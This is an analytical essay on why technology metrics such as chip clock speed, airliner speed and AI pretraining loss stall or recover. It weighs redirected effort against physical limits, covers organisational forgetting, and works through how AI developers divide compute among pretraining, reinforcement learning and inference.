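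To check whether Intel was distorting the result, the science and technology blog Nintil looked at TSMC, which manufactures chips designed by other companies, and at the suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Their effective research grew about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil argues that this also answers the suggestion that researchers had moved on to saving power, because it considers power a problem for chip designers. This argument is only partly convincing, because manufacturers also work on reducing current leakage. TSMC also grew enormously in those years, and a growing company would spend more on research even if the work got no harder.

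Transistor counts kept doubling while research productivity fell 18-fold, so even a fall that large does not imply a ceiling. The fall does mean progress would have slowed sharply if research budgets had stopped growing.

The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Unsurprisingly, this larger increase takes more researchers.

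The choice of which research to count also matters, and can even reverse the result. For American cotton between 1969 and 2009, research productivity fell by a factor of 3.8 if only research on better seeds counts, but rose by about two-thirds if research on protecting crops from pests and weeds counts too.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the broader claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It finds that the average number of patents American firms produced per unit of research increased over 45 years. The magazine *Asterisk*, discussing an earlier version of the study, reports that firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. Breakthrough patents differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, so the increase doesn't seem to come from trivial inventions.

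Asterisk explains the disagreement using seeds. If researchers develop better varieties but farmers don't plant them, crop yields stagnate even though the research succeeded. This is a serious problem for conclusions based on crop yields or economic growth, but it matters less for transistor counts, because a manufacturer only has to put a denser chip on sale. A metric can also approach a ceiling while researchers produce as many patents as ever, if each new idea improves the metric by less.

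The evidence of diminishing returns is more direct for clock speed. Danowitz and colleagues compared the power processors used with the power a scaled-up version of Intel's 80386 would have needed for the same performance. Better design had cut power about eightfold, but the saving then stopped growing. Designers had relied on such savings to raise clock speeds without overheating the chip.

### Does theory place a limit nearby?

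Physics can give reason to expect a ceiling before anyone reaches it. Dennard and colleagues described the leakage problem in 1974, 30 years before it limited clock speeds. The steep rise in drag near the speed of sound limits airliners, and diffraction limits the detail a phone's small lens can capture. Container ships face no comparable barrier at their usual speeds.

A theoretical limit is easy to find for almost any flat metric, but the limit may be far away. Peeters and colleagues note that aircraft of the current type can never reach zero fuel consumption and that the annual percentage savings are shrinking. Forecasts that assume a constant annual percentage saving will therefore be too optimistic. But we can't tell from either point how much fuel an airliner could still save.

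### Did serious attempts fail?

A failed attempt comes closest to the experiment an observer would like to run, but the reason for the failure matters. The SL-7s worked but lost money, so they are evidence about the price of fuel, not about a limit on ship speed. Intel gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4 even though it would have been only about 5% faster than a chip Intel already sold, which suggests that a technical limit was close.

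Companies often keep quiet about failures, and they may cancel a project before finding out whether it would have worked, as Boeing did with the Sonic Cruiser.

### How the five technologies score

"Redirected" and "ceiling" mark the explanation that the evidence favours:

| Question | Cars: fuel economy, 1987–2004 | Airliners: cruise speed since 1960 | Container ships: speed since 2008 | Chips: clock speed since 2004 | Phone cameras: pixel count, 2015–2022 |
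|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did effort fall? | Redirected | Redirected | Redirected | Redirected | Redirected |
| Did other attributes improve faster? | Mixed | Redirected | Redirected | Redirected | Redirected |
| Can specialists go much further? | Redirected | Mixed | Redirected | Ceiling | Redirected |
| Does it respond to prices and rules? | Redirected | Ceiling | Redirected | Ceiling | Redirected |
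| Did effort yield less and less? | Mixed | Unclear | Unclear | Ceiling | Ceiling |
| Is a theoretical limit nearby? | Redirected | Ceiling | Redirected | Ceiling | Ceiling |
| Did serious attempts fail? | Redirected | Mixed | Redirected | Mixed | Redirected |

The entries deserve different weights, so adding them up would be a mistake. All five technologies score "redirected" on whether effort fell, so that question does not distinguish them. The evidence from specialists, price changes and serious attempts deserves the most weight, because in those cases someone had a strong reason to push the metric higher.

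Ships are the clearest case of redirected effort. Chips show both redirected effort and a ceiling. Engineers moved to other work and computers kept improving, but clock speed barely rose, even for people willing to pay for it. Airliners are also a mixed case, since they could fly faster, but only at a cost that hardly any airline would accept. Phone cameras reached a ceiling in the detail that more pixels add to an ordinary photograph, but makers could still raise the pixel count, and did so when they found a use for it in zoom.

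### Excuses after the fact

Once a metric has gone flat, an observer can nearly always find something else that improved and say that effort went there. Companies reorganise often, and executives have good reasons to describe a failure as a change of priorities. If no outcome could count against the claim that effort was redirected, the claim explains little. People who believe in a ceiling can make a similar excuse when the metric rises again, by saying that the limit applied only to the old design.

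The best answer is to make predictions before the outcome is known to anyone. To be testable, a claim of redirected effort should specify:

- which attribute the effort moved to, and roughly how much of it moved
- what would bring the effort back, such as a higher price, a new rule or a new use
- how much the metric would then improve, by when and at what cost
- what result would show that the claim was wrong

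For example, someone in 2004 could have predicted that desktop chips would reach 10 GHz by 2014 if buyers accepted a power rating of 150 watts. Some buyers did accept it, but even in 2024 the fastest of these chips peaked at 6.2 GHz.

The same person could have predicted that expensive petrol and tighter standards would raise the average fuel economy of new vehicles by at least a quarter within 20 years, without loss of power. They would have been right, since fuel economy rose by 41% and power by 23%.

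Both examples rely on hindsight, but Knittel published projections of this kind in 2011. He calculated that new vehicles could average 35 mpg on the official test by 2020 if technology kept improving at its average rate, the mix of cars and light trucks stayed the same, and makers reversed a little under a quarter of the growth in weight and power since 1980. If these conditions had held and fuel economy had still fallen well short, the shortfall would have counted against Knittel's account of the trade-off. Instead, makers built heavier and more powerful vehicles, so the projection was never tested directly.

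Predicting that a metric will stay flat is less useful, because redirected effort and a ceiling would both leave it flat as long as nobody tries to improve it. The IPCC's 1999 forecast of flat airliner speeds has been right so far, but that doesn't show which explanation is correct. A prediction can distinguish them only if it covers what happens when someone tries to fly faster.

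## How quickly a neglected metric can recover

When engineers return to a neglected metric, it may improve suddenly, resume its old rate of improvement from where it stopped, or hardly move. The result depends largely on how much their recent work also helps the old metric and how much they have forgotten.

### How large the jump can be

The model of the car's trade-off frontier, ln(economy) = T − a ln(power), limits how far a neglected metric can jump. Suppose a maker holds power at 100 hp for 20 years and uses all its progress to raise fuel economy from 25 to 37 mpg. Buyers then lose interest in economy. If everything the maker has learned also works in a powerful car, it can return to 25 mpg and offer up to 374 hp.

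Some of the knowledge may be useless for powerful cars. If only a share s carries over, then

increase in power = e^(s × 0.396 ÷ 0.3)

When s is a half, power rises from 100 hp to 193 hp. Half of the knowledge gives the maker only a third of the extra horsepower, and learning the rest at the usual pace would take ten more years. When s is zero, there is no jump, and power grows from 100 hp at 6.8% a year.

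The maker must also give up its 12 mpg of extra fuel economy to make the jump. If buyers insist on keeping 37 mpg, power will again grow by only 6.8% a year, even if all the knowledge carries over.

Carmakers could reuse much of their engineering work, because electronic fuel injection and extra valves helped with both power and economy. Useful knowledge can also build up outside the company. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with combinations of the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A lab that had neglected pretraining could have adopted some of these improvements when it returned. The gains may differ for the largest models, though,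 and Patel and Han measured them with fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

### What sets the pace

A metric recovers fastest when the necessary equipment is already in place. A shipping line whose ships have been sailing below their design speed, for example, can speed them up. Recovery also depends on suppliers. A tent maker that returns to lightweight cloth may find that its weaver has sold the looms. Apple did not have this problem when it raised the pixel count of its phone cameras in 2022, because Sony had announced a 48 MP phone sensor four years earlier.

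If improving a metric requires a new design, the length of the design cycle limits how soon the metric can improve. Boeing launched the 787 in 2004, first flew it in December 2009 and received certification in August 2011, so flight testing and approval alone took 20 months. Phone makers release new models every year. The largest AI training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates cited in *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts.

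Some metrics cover every product in use, so their recovery also depends on how quickly users replace old products. Suppose new airliners burn 20% less fuel than those in service, and airlines replace 4% of their aircraft each year. After five years, the fleet's average fuel burn has fallen by only 4%.

None of this helps if the original reason for neglect remains. Boeing and Airbus have skilled engineers, suppliers and certification experience, but drag still rises steeply near the speed of sound. Sometimes a new obstacle replaces the old one. For example, a container line ordering very fast ships today would have to meet efficiency standards that did not exist in the 1990s.

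### Does unused knowledge decay?

Organisational forgetting is the loss of a company's production experience over time. A well-known case is Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied how many hours of labour Lockheed put into each of the 250 aircraft it built between 1970 and 1984.

Aircraft makers normally expect labour per plane to fall by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. The first 112 Lockheed L-1011s followed this pattern, with labour falling about 30% per doubling. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Labour per plane then rose, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Lockheed's output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and aircraft makers that lay off workers often can't get the same people back.

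Benkard therefore let experience fade:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month

A δ of 1 means the company forgets nothing. Allowing δ to fall below 1 cut the model's squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9. The best estimate of δ was about 0.96 a month, which leaves 61% of experience after a year. By the same estimates, a company that stopped production for two years would need roughly twice as much labour for its next plane as for its last.

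Benkard also used the data to estimate that only about 70% of experience carried over to a new version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, even though Lockheed built both versions in the same plants. The share would probably be lower for a completely different aircraft.

Other explanations fit less well. A strike in late 1977 hardly affected the schedule because output was already very low. Labour per plane peaked when output was high again, whereas it would have peaked when output was lowest if Lockheed had simply kept idle workers on the payroll.

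Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that simpler causes explain the data at least as well as forgetting does. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. According to Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011), they and Kleiner found that costs rose only slightly around strikes at both companies and soon returned to normal. Their model of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 matched actual costs closely by including strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes. Accounting for shortages of parts and labour also left a smaller role for forgetting in the L-1011's costs.

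Strikes are weak evidence about the effects of a long pause, because the same workers return within months and managers keep the production line going until then. The argument about parts shortages is stronger, although Kleiner and colleagues had no data on Lockheed's shortages and used a substitute measure. Benkard's estimate of 4% a month may therefore be too high.

Estimates for wartime shipyards have changed even more. During the Second World War, many American yards built the same standard cargo ship, the Liberty ship, so economists can compare yards with different production histories. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that knowledge decayed by 15% to 25% a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the original records in the National Archives and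 accounted for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more labour, which can look like forgetting. Thompson found much lower rates that "may well be zero". The blog post gives them as 3% to 6% a month.

Small differences in the monthly rate add up over a long pause:

| Estimate | Lost per month | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% | under 1% |
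| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% | 23% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, as the blog post reports | 3–6% | 48–69% | 11–33% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, lowest possibility | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A company can lose experience because its workers get rusty or because they leave. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two effects using records of individual paramedics' ambulance runs in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Staff turnover caused about twice as much forgetting as the decay of individual skills. If engineers are similar, a company that moves them to another project avoids about two-thirds of the loss it would have if they left.

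### From production skill to research skill

These studies measure how well people perform familiar tasks. Benkard attributes learning in aircraft plants mainly to workers repeating the same jobs. Lockheed's union contract made disruption worse by giving senior workers first claim on vacancies, so filling one job could move as many as ten people into new jobs.

Research knowledge should last longer, because much of it survives in papers, code and data. David and Brachet note that forgetting can be worse when a company fails to record its experience. Patel and Han's results suggest that outside researchers may also continue work that a company abandons.

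Some research skills still depend on practice. Training a very large language model requires keeping thousands of chips working together for months and noticing early when something has gone wrong. A team that hasn't done this for two years may be slower at it, and its old methods may not suit new chips. The shipyard and aircraft estimates are probably too pessimistic for written findings, but they could be a reasonable guide for skills like these.

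### Recovery times compared

In this table, the recovery time runs from when conditions became favourable again until the metric passed its old level or, for airliner fuel burn, began to improve quickly again. The times are approximate:

| Metric | Pause or decline | Time to recover | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of bulk carriers | About 10 years, to 2021 | Months | Freight rates |
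| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 2023 to early 2026 | Months | Training runs and computing power |
| Pixel count of Apple's best phones | 2015–2022 | One generation | Availability of sensors |
| Fuel economy of new US vehicles | 1987–2004 | 5 to 6 years | Petrol prices, standards and new models |
| Power of new US vehicles | 1975–1981 | About 10 years | Cheaper petrol and electronic fuel injection |
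| Fuel burn of new airliners | 1990–2005 | About 10 years | Design and certification |
| Airliner cruise speed | Since about 1960 | No recovery | Drag and fuel costs |
| Chip clock speed | Since 2004 | No return to the old pace | Leakage and heat |

The length of a pause does not predict recovery time well. Car power took longer to recover from a six-year decline than pixel counts did from a seven-year pause. The time needed to put a new design on sale seems to matter more, although eight cases are too few to be sure.

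### One-off catch-up or lasting acceleration

A recovering metric may improve very quickly while engineers apply what they learned during the pause. If it then returns to its old rate of improvement, the recovery was a one-off catch-up rather than a lasting acceleration.

Suppose the carmaker takes four years to turn its 20 years of accumulated knowledge into power. Counting new progress as well, power grows by 49% a year and reaches about 490 hp. By then the carmaker has used up the accumulated knowledge, so growth falls back to 6.8% a year and power reaches about 635 hp after another four years. Someone who assumed that 49% growth would continue would have predicted nearly 2,400 hp.

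Knowing why a metric rose can therefore help to predict how long the rise will last. gw argues that OpenAI's 2026 improvement is consistent with a catch-up, in which the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of research at once and used computing power that was already available. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests something similar about RL. Developers were rapidly raising the computing power they used for RL towards the level used for pretraining, and if the gains stopped once it reached that level, the episode would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

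A lasting acceleration needs a source of progress that doesn't run out, such as AI systems that keep making research faster. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks another burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. If such bursts came often enough, they would amount to a lasting acceleration.

The number of later data points needed to tell the two apart depends on how noisy the metric is. Let b be the extra improvement per release on the faster trend, and s the typical scatter of individual releases around the trend. For the difference in slope to be at least twice its standard error, the number of evenly spaced releases n must satisfy

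n × (n² − 1) ≥ 48 × (s ÷ b)²

| Scatter compared with extra improvement per release | Releases needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 3 |
| Equal | 4 |
| Twice as large | 6 |
| Four times as large | 10 |

All these releases must come after a catch-up would have ended, because until then both explanations predict a steep line. The numbers are minimums because they assume that we know the old slope exactly and that the errors of different releases are unrelated.

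Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted trends in which OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If OpenAI released a new base model every four months, the loss would fall by about 0.045 more per release on the faster trend than on the slower one. If the scatter around the trend were also about 0.045, an observer would need at least four models from after the possible catch-up to tell the two trends apart, and those would take a year or more to appear.

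An early judgement based on little data can be right. METR first estimated that the length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled every seven months, but noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* calls that suggestion "pretty speculative" because it rested on six data points. Results from later models confirmed the faster pace, with task length doubling about every 3.5 months.

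More flexible curves do not make up for having too few points. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that an extra parameter can always make a line fit the last point perfectly. A jump and a change of slope can also occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found a good fit to Anthropic's capability scores with a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards.

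Other metrics can provide a check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four metrics and found that a single straight line was the best fit for the one based on a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training may not have focused on that test's conditions, which are a limit of five attempts and no outside tools.

It also helps to plot each company separately. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did only in late 2025. A chart of the best model from any company could make these look like two accelerations of the whole field, when each company may have sped up only once, as it adopted large-scale RL.

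## Speed, price and reasoning as rivals to pretraining in AI models

At any moment an AI developer has a fixed number of chips to divide among four main uses: pretraining, RL, experiments that test ideas before a long training run, and inference (answering users). Using more chips for pretraining leaves fewer for the other three. The developer can rent more chips over a year or two, but it still has to divide them among the same uses.

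### How developers divide their chips

OpenAI's stock of chips grew quickly while its loss was flat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the computing power of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold rise in two years, so a general lack of chips does not fully explain the flat loss, and how OpenAI used its chips also matters.

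By the same estimates, OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and development (R&D), which includes all training, and half for inference. R&D had a larger share in 2024. Anthropic leans more towards R&D. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, roughly a 60:40 split. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

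The training runs that produce released models take up a minority of AI developers' R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. They probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

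None of these figures separates pretraining from RL, the division that matters most for the loss. But they show that a company can multiply its R&D budget without doing a larger pretraining run, because most of the increase can go to experiments.

### Why a larger base model costs more on every use

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its network. Generating a token involves roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Training needs about 6N per token, because the procedure also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the developer pays for them once. It pays for the 2N operations again with every token it serves. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those.)

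A larger model is also slower. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token it generates, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If each parameter takes one byte, one chip needs 21 milliseconds to read a model of 70 billion parameters, which limits it to about 48 tokens a second. A model of 35 billion parameters could reach 96 tokens a second. At those speeds, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would take three and a half minutes at the larger size and less than two at the smaller.

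Developers lower the cost of each token by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the parameters once to add a token to every user's answer. Larger groups make each token cheaper but usually slow down each answer. Spreading the model over more chips makes each token more expensive but usually speeds up each answer. Developers can trade speed against price with any model, but a smaller model is both faster and cheaper.

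OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, its large model of February 2025. These prices were 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thinks they probably reflect the model's size.

### Training a smaller model for longer

A developer can often reach the same loss with a smaller model by training it on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to their losses:

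L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the floor below which the loss can't fall. The term with N is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for too few training tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the experiments poorly, mostly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots on a published chart and fitted the formula again:

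L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind's own model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Halving the parameters raises the first penalty from 0.0815 to 0.1037. To get back to the same loss, the developer has to cut the second penalty from 0.0752 to 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times as many tokens:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 35 billion |
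| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.65 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| Operations to train | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token served | 140 billion | 70 billion |

The smaller model takes about 30% more computation to train and half as much to serve. The extra training takes 1.8 × 10²³ operations and each token served saves 70 billion, so the smaller model uses less computation overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service with a billion users who each receive 250 tokens a day would serve that many in ten days. Someone who tracked only the loss would see no progress from one model to the other, although the computation needed to serve users had halved.

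Shrinking the model again is much less attractive. A model with 17.5 billion parameters would need 29 trillion training tokens and over five times the original's training computation. It would have to serve about 66 trillion tokens before it used less total computation than the 35-billion-parameter model. Below about 11 billion parameters, the loss penalty for model size alone exceeds the original model's two penalties combined, so no amount of training text could bring the smaller model's loss down to the original's.

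This scaling law is historical. It describes models that DeepMind had trained by 2022, most of them on no more than 500 billion tokens, and the example extrapolates well beyond that. The constants are also uncertain. For B, the estimate is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Applying three published fits of DeepMind's experiments to the same example gives very different answers:

| Fit | Tokens the smaller model needs | Change in training computation | Pays off after |
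|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' original | 2.6 trillion | −8% | Immediately |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.65 trillion | +30% | 2.5 trillion tokens |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 9.2 trillion | +230% | 19 trillion tokens |

The last row uses constants from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which fitted the formula only to the smaller training runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this approach as widely used. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that, on one collection of training runs, had about a third of the error when predicting the loss of larger models. Under all three fits in the table, a developer that serves enough tokens should prefer the smaller model, but the threshold ranges from zero to 19 trillion tokens.

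Companies with popular AI services can save a lot by making inference cheaper. OpenAI earned about $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion of that on inference compute, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?*. Halving that bill would have saved $2 billion in five months. By comparison, Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so making them 30% longer would have cost another $150 million.

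### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI trained a much larger base model, GPT-4.5, with about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, but many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he thinks OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-4.5's cool reception doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much ten times the compute should improve benchmark scores. Meta released eight of these models within eight months, in sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It had little time to improve its methods between them, so the differences in their scores mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted. However, OpenAI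 had almost two years after GPT-4 to improve its methods, so one might have expected GPT-4.5 to clearly beat a trend based on compute alone.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely needed less compute for its final training run than GPT-4.5, and Transformer reports that this was true of pretraining. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Tripling post-training therefore added only about 2% to the compute for a training run, while tripling pretraining roughly tripled it. Epoch AI argues that after the first reasoning models, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining.

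Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new post-training methods, a developer could match it by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But RL makes the model attempt many tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and the new methods took many experiments to get right. They also needed high-quality training tasks that OpenAI did not yet have. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had no time to run the experiments and collect the tasks, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

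The cost of serving GPT-5 may have mattered less than the worked example suggests. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could have pretrained a large model, trained a smaller one to imitate it (a method called distillation), and served only the smaller model to users. High serving costs are therefore a strong reason not to sell access to a huge base model, but a weaker reason not to train one.

### The chip shortage

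Each full generation of GPT up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations. Josh You told Transformer that a training run of that size would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, so the run could have occupied about half of them for three months. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed them for inference and experiments.

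The chips would also have had to work together. GPT-4.5's training run was already too large for any single cluster that OpenAI could use. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, saying the company "had to go to multicluster training", which meant changing the software it had used for GPT-4.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a single data centre large enough for a very large run, and its experience is less encouraging for pretraining. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet the result was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI's training methods were behind those of its rivals. If so, this is evidence that compute alone was not enough, and that the experiments on which other companies were spending their chips had some value for pretraining as well.

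Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Log-linear returns mean that every tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement. A tenfold increase is cheap for a training stage that takes up 1% of the budget, so developers will make several of those before they pay for a tenfold increase in pretraining. Once reinforcement learning (RL), the stage that trains reasoning, has grown as large as pretraining, its next tenfold increase costs as much as pretraining's, and pretraining becomes competitive again.

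Based on this view, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that RL compute could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, which is consistent with that forecast. But OpenAI's first large data centre in Abilene, Texas, had opened a few months earlier, so we can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI returned to pretraining because RL had become expensive or because it had more chips.

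### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of reasoning

Reasoning models moved some of the cost of better performance from training to use. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL helps mainly by letting a model make good use of much longer reasoning, which the developer pays for each time the model answers.

He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on AIME, a mathematics competition. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases to achieve the same gain:

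increase in RL compute = (increase in inference compute)²

Matching the gain from a 100-fold rise in inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute, and matching the gain from a threefold rise takes about ten times as much. Ord checked this against OpenAI's o3, which had about ten times as much RL training as its predecessor, o1, and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

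Like McGrew, Ord thinks scaling RL was cheap only while RL was small relative to pretraining. Ten times more RL raises the total training cost by just 9% if RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, but multiplies it by 5.5 if the two cost the same. Ord expected developers to reach equal costs soon, and predicted in November 2025 that one or two more jumps would end cheap RL scaling.

Ord gives a possible reason for the poor returns in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model can learn roughly three bits of information from every token. In RL with a simple pass or fail, it learns at most one bit from an entire attempt, which may run to 10,000 tokens or even a million. Ord accepts that this comparison has limits, because graders can award partial credit and knowing whether a solution works may be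 worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty website comment.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000 figure is uncertain because it comes from slopes estimated from a few points on charts with little detail. RL methods have also improved since o1. In a study at much smaller scale, one method's score rose more than twice as steeply with compute as another's. If OpenAI had doubled the slope of its own RL curve, matching a 100-fold rise in inference compute would take about 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times.

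A given capability also quickly gets cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much each, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year.

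Epoch AI estimates that, overall, the cost of a given task falls five- to tenfold each year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower one. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because distilled models do better on them than on other work.

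The two positions can be reconciled because Epoch AI is describing the price of a fixed capability, while Ord is describing the price of the newest one. A company that always wants the best model available pays the launch price every time, however fast last year's capability gets cheaper.

Ord's figures also imply that pretraining was still worth returning to. He estimates, very roughly, that increasing pretraining compute 100-fold is worth as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold or RL compute a million-fold. By those numbers, a tenfold increase in compute helped most when it went to pretraining, even throughout the flat stretch. Pretraining lost priority because it was already the largest item in the training budget, so a tenfold increase was very expensive. This is close to McGrew's view, although Ord said pretraining had stalled and was much less optimistic about what would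 come next.

### Price and speed in 2026

Chips became more productive in 2026, but customers wanted more tokens than developers could supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the cost of compute was falling fast but usage was rising even faster. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Supply also grew quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work.

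Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic, short of compute, bought more under short-term contracts at prices well above those in its long-term ones. Largely as a result, its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. When extra chips are this expensive, each chip reserved for a long pretraining run costs a developer a lot, whether it rents a replacement or turns customers away.

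Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, to $17 billion, so growth from other sources, mainly higher usage, added about ten times as much as the price cuts and discounts removed. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says Anthropic can cope with falling prices if usage grows faster than the price per token falls.

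Some customers pay extra for speed. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model that produced output up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the standard price. Suppose a programmer needs 10,000 tokens of output and the standard mode produces 50 a second. At $25 per million tokens, the output costs 25 cents and takes 200 seconds. At fast mode's top speed, it costs $1.50 and takes 80 seconds. The programmer pays $1.25 to save two minutes, or $37.50 per hour of waiting. That is worthwhile for someone whose time costs more and who has nothing else to do while waiting, but a waste of money for a job that runs overnight. Airlines weigh time against fuel in the same way when they set a cost index.

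Buyers who compare models by the price of a token can easily choose the wrong one, as the FrontierMath example shows. A better measure is

cost per finished task = (model cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

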